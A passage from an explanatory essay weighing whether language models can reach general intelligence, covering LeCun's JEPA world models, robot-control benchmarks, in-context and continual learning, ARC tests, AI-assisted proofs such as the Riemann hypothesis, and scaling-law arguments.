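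Unlike other researchers who think language models need physical experience, LeCun says a world model should leave out unnecessary detail. IT之家 mentions a Google DeepMind paper by Tom Zahavy, which proposes that AI systems run simulations with virtual bodies to build physical intuition before they write formulas or code. LeCun agrees that this intuition is missing, but he says a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator.

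The best-known test of the design is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran and colleagues. They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on over a million hours of unlabeled internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They used the predictor to control robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the data. The robots picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A rival system trained to imitate actions succeeded in at most 15%.

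That is an impressive result from 62 hours. But planning took about 16 seconds per action, and for the pick-and-place tasks the researchers supplied images of the intermediate goals as well as the final one, so the system did not find the subgoals itself. Simply grasping the box worked in only 25% of trials. Results also depended on the camera's position, and the team tried positions by hand until one worked.

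*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. It learns directly from pixels in a few hours on a single graphics chip, using only the two terms in the formula above. It plans up to 48 times as fast as a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder and beat that model at pushing a block into position. It did worse than its rivals in the simplest test, moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect that SIGReg forced the representations to spread out in many directions when the environment had only a few things to represent. All the control tasks were simulated and short.

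AMI Labs, LeCun's company, aims to turn this approach into systems that remember, reason at length and handle new tasks without training, and hopes eventually to become the main provider of intelligent systems. Some of its intended customers have data that language models were not designed for. According to LeCun, an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors that each take 5,000 measurements a second, or 125 million in total, and very little of that data has been described in words. A JEPA could be the better tool for such data even if language models reached general intelligence first.

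### Whether language models see the world as vision models do

Balestriero and LeCun compare JEPAs and next-token prediction more directly. They start from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways as they get larger. For example, a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text might both place dogs near wolves and far from bridges.

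Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of this for JEPAs, which learn from pairs of observations that should have similar representations. In a "good" pair, two separate observations show the same scene, such as "a man slices bread" and "someone is cutting a loaf". The wording differs, so an encoder can match the two only by representing the scene. In a "bad" pair, both parts come from one observation, such as two fragments of the same caption. The fragments share the writer's choice of words, and the encoder may learn that instead of the scene.

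The theorem says that JEPAs trained separately on text and images will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if four conditions hold:

- The pairs in both kinds of data connect the same states of the world.
- Each observation fully determines the state it shows.
- Training finds the best possible solution for the whole population of data.
- That solution is unique apart from rotation.

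The proof is short because, under these conditions, the two training problems are the same problem written in different coordinates. Real data do not meet these conditions. For example, a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets all the requirements exactly.

They also show that the next-token loss has the same form as a JEPA's loss, with one term that rewards prediction and another that prevents collapse. Next-token training pairs the beginning of a text with what follows, which makes for bad pairs because both parts share an author and a style. They therefore expect language models to match vision models only slowly, but they present this as a prediction to test, not a consequence of the theorem.

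Their main test uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image and its caption, they find the ten most similar images according to DINOv2, a vision model, and the ten most similar captions according to the text model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours the two lists share. Random lists would score about .01.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good pairs | 109 million | .184 |
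| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | .154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | .151 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | .111 |
| JEPA with bad pairs, same texts | 109 million | .088 |

The two large language models were trained on over 100 times as much text as the winning JEPA. In a second comparison, a JEPA trained on good pairs scored .109 after 21.6 million samples, about the same as the next-token model after 900 million. The claim that good pairs need 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison. However, Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token model before 900 million samples, so it may have reached that level sooner. The reduction is 14-fold when counted in tokens, because each JEPA sample contains three texts.

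Part of the JEPA's advantage comes from extra information, because its training requires knowing which texts describe the same image. To check how much this explains, in a smaller experiment the researchers gave a next-token model pairs of captions for the same photograph. Its score rose only from .122 to .132, while the JEPA reached .232, so the training method also matters.

A bigger problem is that two of the three descriptions of each web image came from an AI captioner that had looked at the image, using a vision system trained on matched images and text. The "text-only" JEPA therefore learned indirectly from images. When the team replaced the AI captions with plain paraphrases in a smaller run, the score fell from .107 to .060. The .184 is also an average of three runs that excludes a fourth, which used a stronger penalty against collapse and scored .121. Including it lowers the average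 to .168, which is still higher than the language models' scores.

Even if the result holds up, it is far from general intelligence. A score of .184 means the JEPA and DINOv2 share 1.84 of ten neighbours on average, against 1.54 for Qwen2.5-72B and DINOv2. The JEPA turns a sentence into a list of numbers and cannot write a reply, whereas Qwen2.5-72B can answer questions and write programs despite its lower score. DINOv2, the standard of comparison, is not generally intelligent either. The theorem does not cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, which are the ones LeCun wants to use as world models.

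The experiment supports his view that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn what the world looks like. But the language models scored many times higher than chance, so text evidently contains a good deal of visual structure. An inefficient method may still outperform the alternatives if developers can afford to scale it up.

### Cars and household robots

LeCun's most persuasive evidence is what machines cannot do. He often cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are hard for AI and vice versa. When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. According to the Indian newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), LeCun replied sarcastically that we have superintelligence but still no Level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. He repeated his point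 that a teenager can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

LeCun is right that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere. Andhrajyothy notes that even Tesla's new Cybercab is only Level 4, which restricts it to certain areas and conditions. But the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive are a misleading measure of how fast people learn, because a 17-year-old has already spent roughly 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and how people behave. LeCun counts this experience himself when he argues that children have more data than language models. The 20 hours should be compared with how much extra practice a pretrained model needs.

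By that measure, general-purpose language models improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one video of a person doing a new task, and the model then controlled a robot arm to do the same. It had no special training for robots. In a separate test, it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Another popular demonstration, a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, deserves less weight because, according to Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026), an OpenAI employee set it up and the impressive version came after five iterations.

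In November, the robotics company XDOF tested models more systematically by having them operate real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model in this test to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in 143 attempts.

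Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test in which each model controlled a humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. The test then used ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The small number of practice episodes makes the test directly relevant to LeCun's complaint in April that agents need "enormous numbers of examples", though a simulated robot avoids many of the difficulties of a real one.

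*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's more specialized approach, a vision-language-action model that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. It succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0% on both tasks for the previous model, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). A humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A second model kept track of the overall job while the vision-language-action model moved the arms and hands.

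The 96% is hard to interpret because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If it is the chance of placing each part correctly, and the errors are independent, a kit of 20 parts would be complete only 44% of the time, so a factory would need a way to catch the mistakes.

Results in robot control count against the core claim that no system built around a language model can reach general intelligence, at least insofar as that claim rests on physical tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in robot control, ahead of every system designed for it. In November, the best system succeeded in at least four attempts out of five on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. This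 would be very hard to explain if language models had no usable knowledge of the physical world.

The results do not show that text is enough, because these models also learn from images. In the September experiments, GPT-6 Astra chose where the robot's hand should go, but conventional software worked out the joint angles. GPT-6 Astra was too slow to control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, and the robot ran for only five seconds. This division of labour is not a weakness in itself, since LeCun's hierarchical design would also leave fast movements to a lower level. But a language model that depends on other software for balance and fine control has not learned those skills.

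Robots still have not met LeCun's household test. He says any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher on the first attempt. The best model fails more than half the time on XDOF's tasks. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, the leading system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, especially since most of the gain came from a couple of model releases.

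## Learning new tasks and discovering new results

When GPT-6 Astra watched one video of a task and then repeated it with a robot arm, its parameters did not change, so it kept nothing it had learned after the session ended. Critics say that language models therefore cannot learn new skills after training, and that they only recombine their training data. A system with both limits could not do a scientist's work, and would struggle in any job that people learn by doing.

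### Learning with fixed parameters

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so a user who corrects the same mistake every day does not change the model. The model can still learn from the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) isolated this ability in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For each prompt, they picked a new random rule, a weighted sum of 20 numbers, and showed a Transformer some inputs with the correct outputs before asking it to predict the output for another input. The model could not have memorized the rule, yet its predictions were almost as accurate as those of least squares, the standard method for such problems. Training had taught the model a procedure for learning linear rules that it could run without changing its parameters.

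In-context learning also works on a larger scale. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 example sentences in its prompt, learned to translate into Kalamang, a New Guinea language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. So the unqualified claim that language models cannot learn after training is false.

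Retaining what they learn is harder for language models. If an employee's work produces 10,000 tokens an hour, a 2,000-hour year produces 20 million tokens, twenty times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. Agents get around this by writing notes to files and searching them later, but notes work better for facts than for skills. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, although much office work is easier to explain in writing than saxophone technique.

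The alternative is to keep training the model. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the updates that teach a new skill overwrite parameters that older skills depend on. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses in-context learning to reduce this forgetting. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a demonstration of the task in its prompt. A second copy attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the model trains on its own attempts instead of somebody else's text, its parameters change less. It learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, whereas ordinary training on the demonstrations caused much more forgetting.

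*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve. The model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters before the next round. With an open model and a few hundred dollars of computation per problem, the researchers improved on the best known results in several areas, including a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős and the speed of programs for graphics chips. They wanted one excellent solution to each problem, so it did not matter if the model got worse at everything else, but it would matter for an assistant that has to stay good at everything.

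Autoregressive generation does not prevent any of this. The remaining obstacles are forgetting, cost and safety. A company that tests one fixed set of parameters before release would need a way to test a model that changes with every customer.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks that language models are the wrong starting point. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. An agent acts, compares the outcome with what it expected, and changes if the two differ. A deployed language model's parameters stay the same even when it gets an unexpected reply. Sutton also objects that predicting the next token is not a goal in the outside world, and that without such a goal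 there is no standard for judging one action better than another.

David Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data cannot contain discoveries that no human has made. An agent that generates its own data by acting does not have this limit, and its data improve as the agent improves.

Much of this is an argument for the training claim, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already answers part of it. A model that trains by running code has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. An agent can also revise its plan within a session when its program fails a test. But most deployed models stop learning from experience at release. A company can train the next version on records of the last one's work, but that version is unlikely to retain a lesson about one customer's accounts. This process also takes months, longer than a new employee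 would need to absorb a correction.

Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, while the physical world has to be learned from experience. So new theorems alone would not refute his view.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the idea of learning efficiency a formal definition. Leaving out some weights, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

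generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

The average covers tasks on which the system reaches a given level of skill. Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has seen. If two systems play a new game equally well, but one practised for an hour and the other for a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A huge training set therefore lowers a language model's score.

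Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to limit how much prior experience helps. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, publishes the cost per task.

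| Test | Date of result | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 88% | about $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (launch) | Leading models | below 1% | – |

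The cost of a similar score on ARC-AGI-1 fell almost 400-fold in a year. Reasoning models scored only a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025, so a launch score is a poor guide to what models can do nine months later. ARC-AGI-3 also uses a severe scoring rule. It squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as a person would score 1%.

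These results refute the idea that language models can only solve puzzles they have seen before. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by experience and the scores are not adjusted for it. A developer can generate millions of similar grid puzzles, and outsiders have no way to know how many a model was trained on.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

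If a model produces something that is not in its data, the new ability may come from reinforcement learning, or pretraining may have supplied it already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With a chance p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

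pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An invented example with two problems shows why k matters:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average solved with 1 attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average solved with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to most of the trained models' correct solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

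Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that some of the base models' successes are lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics contest used to evaluate these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts per problem. But guessing cannot explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

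Longer or different training can change the result. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on varied problems, and the model then solved some kinds of problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model learned to solve longer combinations, which is a new skill even though it recombines known operations. Ordinary training on worked examples did not teach it this skill.

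The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write any proof, as would random typing. The claim that an ability is "already in the base model" is therefore meaningful only for a feasible number of attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a trillion to one in ten, it has in practice added an ability.

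### What would count as a discovery

"Recombination" is a similarly broad term, since every proof recombines known rules of logic. A more useful version of the claim is that a model cannot find truths that its data do not already single out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examines this claim using a theory that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala developed to explain why language models make up facts. In the original theory, unseen truths look much like unseen falsehoods and are far outnumbered by them, so no learning algorithm has a realistic chance of making a discovery.

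The paper replaces this assumption with a "frontier" of conjectures that the data make more plausible than noise without settling whether they are true. A model can make discoveries on this frontier only by also producing falsehoods, and the paper derives a bound on the ratio of falsehoods to discoveries. If one frontier conjecture in a thousand were true, a model would produce about 999 errors for each discovery. Sorting through them could take more effort than the discovery is worth in history or medicine, but in mathematics a proof checker can reject the failed proofs with almost no effort.

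### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln x of being prime. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million.

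AI had already made progress on the problem. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function lie exactly on one line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of the line, and an earlier AI proof had reduced this distance to 3/8. Even so, just before Alpöge announced a full proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one in about 2035.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on the collaboration. By his account, he directed the work toward combining two ideas, one of them new, from a simplified problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

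His main example involves the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method limits the number of points by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 can have zeros repeated ten times at no more than ten points. Finding repeated zeros involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over numbers up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

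He released the proof on November 20 as 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

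A 76,000-line version of the proof, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

### The 3-SAT algorithm and matrix multiplication

Two other results went against what many experts believed. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas in which each bracket contains at most three terms. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and decades of work had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that some exponential growth is unavoidable.

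Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c above 1, the algorithm takes fewer than cⁿ steps on large enough formulas. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Ten days later, OpenAI released a refutation by its own AI, with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so whether P equals NP is still open, as is the limit that Lin and colleagues derived from that question.

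The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. The school method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Human researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected its true value to be 2. Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 and then proved that no method can do better. With that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8.

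In both cases, much of the training text described the opposite conclusion as likely. A model that only repeated the majority view would have tried to defend the Exponential Time Hypothesis or to bring the exponent closer to 2. McCoy and colleagues measured a bias towards likely text in earlier models, but this bias evidently does not prevent discoveries on questions that a proof can settle.

### Marcus on human guidance and formal checking

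The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it brings general intelligence much closer. Marcus (2026) first points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that an exceptional mathematician who also understands AI guided the system for months. He doubts that current AI could have produced the proof alone, and argues that nobody would have needed to guide it if general intelligence had arrived.

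He may be right about this proof, but it is hard to tell because the evidence is mostly Alpöge's account, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) lists this kind of missing evidence among several problems in research on AI reasoning. Without transcripts of the human's part and records of failed attempts, readers cannot tell where an idea came from or how often the method fails.

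But the 3-SAT result refutes the objection as a general claim about AI mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's repeated guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. People still played an important role by choosing those problems, but they did not steer the solutions.

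Marcus also calls the proof inelegant, at 250,000 pages, and says that it had so far yielded no new techniques or general lessons. The page count came from Alpöge, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called it a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, which is still far too long to read. The short version appeared three days after Marcus wrote. Alpöge's letter describes several new techniques, including the chain of theta lifts, although other mathematicians have yet to work out how useful they are.

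Marcus mainly emphasizes the tools. Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have no comparable tools, and their answers can rarely be formally proved. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that did not carry over to much else.

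Lean explains less of the result than he suggests. He calls it a "symbolic AI solving system", but here it was mainly used to check steps, and a checker cannot propose a chain of theta lifts. The core claim covers systems with tools and verifiers, so a language model that needs a checker still counts against it. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, general-purpose language models also write software and control robots.

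His point about checking holds up much better. All three results, including the 3-SAT algorithm, are in fields where a computer can confirm a proof. Aaronson notes that several AI results had needed retractions, but none of those had Lean certificates. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that advanced AI could cause human extinction, interprets the evidence similarly but is alarmed by it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to work for anything one can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI.

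### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy (2026), who worked on Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, accepts that AI can prove theorems but argues in *LLMs can't jump* that it cannot invent the assumptions from which a new theory starts. The paper uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Given the rule that rain makes streets wet, deduction predicts a wet street on a rainy day. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction starts from a surprising wet street and guesses a cause, such as rain in the night or a burst pipe. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that invention requires.

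His evidence is Einstein's discovery of general relativity. A system that learns by reducing prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, because Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that looked for the simplest adjustment would probably have added a planet too, instead of replacing the geometry of space.

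Deduction could not have given Einstein his starting point either, because it only works out what given assumptions imply. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even have avoided the mistake that delayed him by two years. But someone would have to give the model the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein reached it by imagining that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. Zahavy therefore thinks AI needs physical simulations, in which it could, for example, cut the cable of an imaginary lift.

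The history supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Zahavy says that Einstein started from a contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and theories in which influences travel through fields. He also grants that an AI searching the literature could find such a contradiction. That would give it a reason to look for a new theory even when the prediction error is close to zero. Another clue was that all bodies fall at the same rate, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. Einstein used a physical image, but that does not rule out reaching the same principle in another way.

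*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) raises Max Planck as a counterexample. To derive a formula for the radiation of hot objects, Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts, and no bodily sensation suggested the idea. The paper also discusses an exception, proposed by the researcher Farmer, for recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same. Such recognition would depend more on a good common notation than on having a body. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) finds four routes to new mathematics and leaves open whether all are abduction in Peirce's sense.

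The 3-SAT algorithm does not refute Zahavy directly, because the problem and the axioms were fixed in advance and he classes theorem proving as deduction. But someone has to think of a construction before a checker can verify it by deduction, and Claude's chain of theta lifts began as a guess about what could serve the same purpose as repeated zeros. Zahavy limits his proposal for physical simulation to the physical sciences but says that the jump is necessary everywhere, including mathematics. If he is right, Claude seems to have made one without a body. His argument applies only to empirical science if mathematics can do without the jump.

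The evidence is thinner for discovering new results. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debatable because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from AI systems such as Co-Scientist. However, confirming a hypothesis within an accepted theory is very different from replacing the theory. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proposes the more practical approach of measuring how often a model gives the standard answer when that answer is provably ruled out. A direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it finds the equivalence principle, but there is far less text from that period than current models train on.

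### Judgement without quick feedback

In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist cheating and stay informative as models improve, and its designer may not find out for months whether it does.

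This supports Marcus's view that success in mathematics does not carry over automatically. It also supports a modest version of Zahavy's view, since deciding what to measure is closer to choosing assumptions than to working out their consequences. But it is weak evidence of a fixed limit, because METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. The low number of useful designs would also be more informative if it were compared with the share of human proposals that the same staff would accept.

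Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each data point needs expert judges, who can disagree. The lack of clear feedback also makes the tasks hard to train on, so slow progress could reflect too little training signal as easily as a missing ability. Companies still leave decisions about which research is worth pursuing to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

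## Whether more data and computation keep paying

Until about 2024, AI companies improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Critics say this approach has diminishing returns, with each improvement requiring more data and computation than the last. Hardly anyone disputes this, because the formulas that companies use to plan their training show the same pattern. People do disagree about whether something else can make up for it.

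### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the loss:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is not fully predictable. The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94.

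Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data. Starting from Chinchilla, the amounts grow quickly:

| Data term | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.163 | 1.4 trillion |
| 0.082 | 17 trillion |
| 0.041 | 198 trillion |
| 0.020 | 2,350 trillion |

Halving the size term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much computation.

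The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got a data exponent of about 0.37, which means that halving the data term takes less than seven times as much data. Both versions also assume a fixed training method and kind of text. A better network or cleaner data changes the constants, so "12 times as much data" applies only if nothing else improves.

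### What a small fall in loss is worth

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct next token therefore rose from 40% to 47%, which seems a small improvement for three and a half years of work.

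A small drop in average loss can reflect a large gain in ability, though, because most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred is a decisive step in solving a problem, and a better model gives the right step a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.022. A solution with five such steps now succeeds 59% of the time instead of once in 100,000 attempts. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year between 2022 and early 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

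A model could also lower its average loss by 0.022 by getting slightly better at predicting how programmers lay out their comments, which would be worth very little. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot predict at what loss general intelligence would appear, or whether it would appear at all. Pachocki links OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs to a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). But Pachocki made the first link only after the breakthroughs. As Yudkowsky commented when the figures came out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

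### The supply of text

The last row of the data table probably requires more text than people have published. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust the high-quality text before 2026. In their 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. They moved the date later partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work as well as books and other selected sources, and partly because a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

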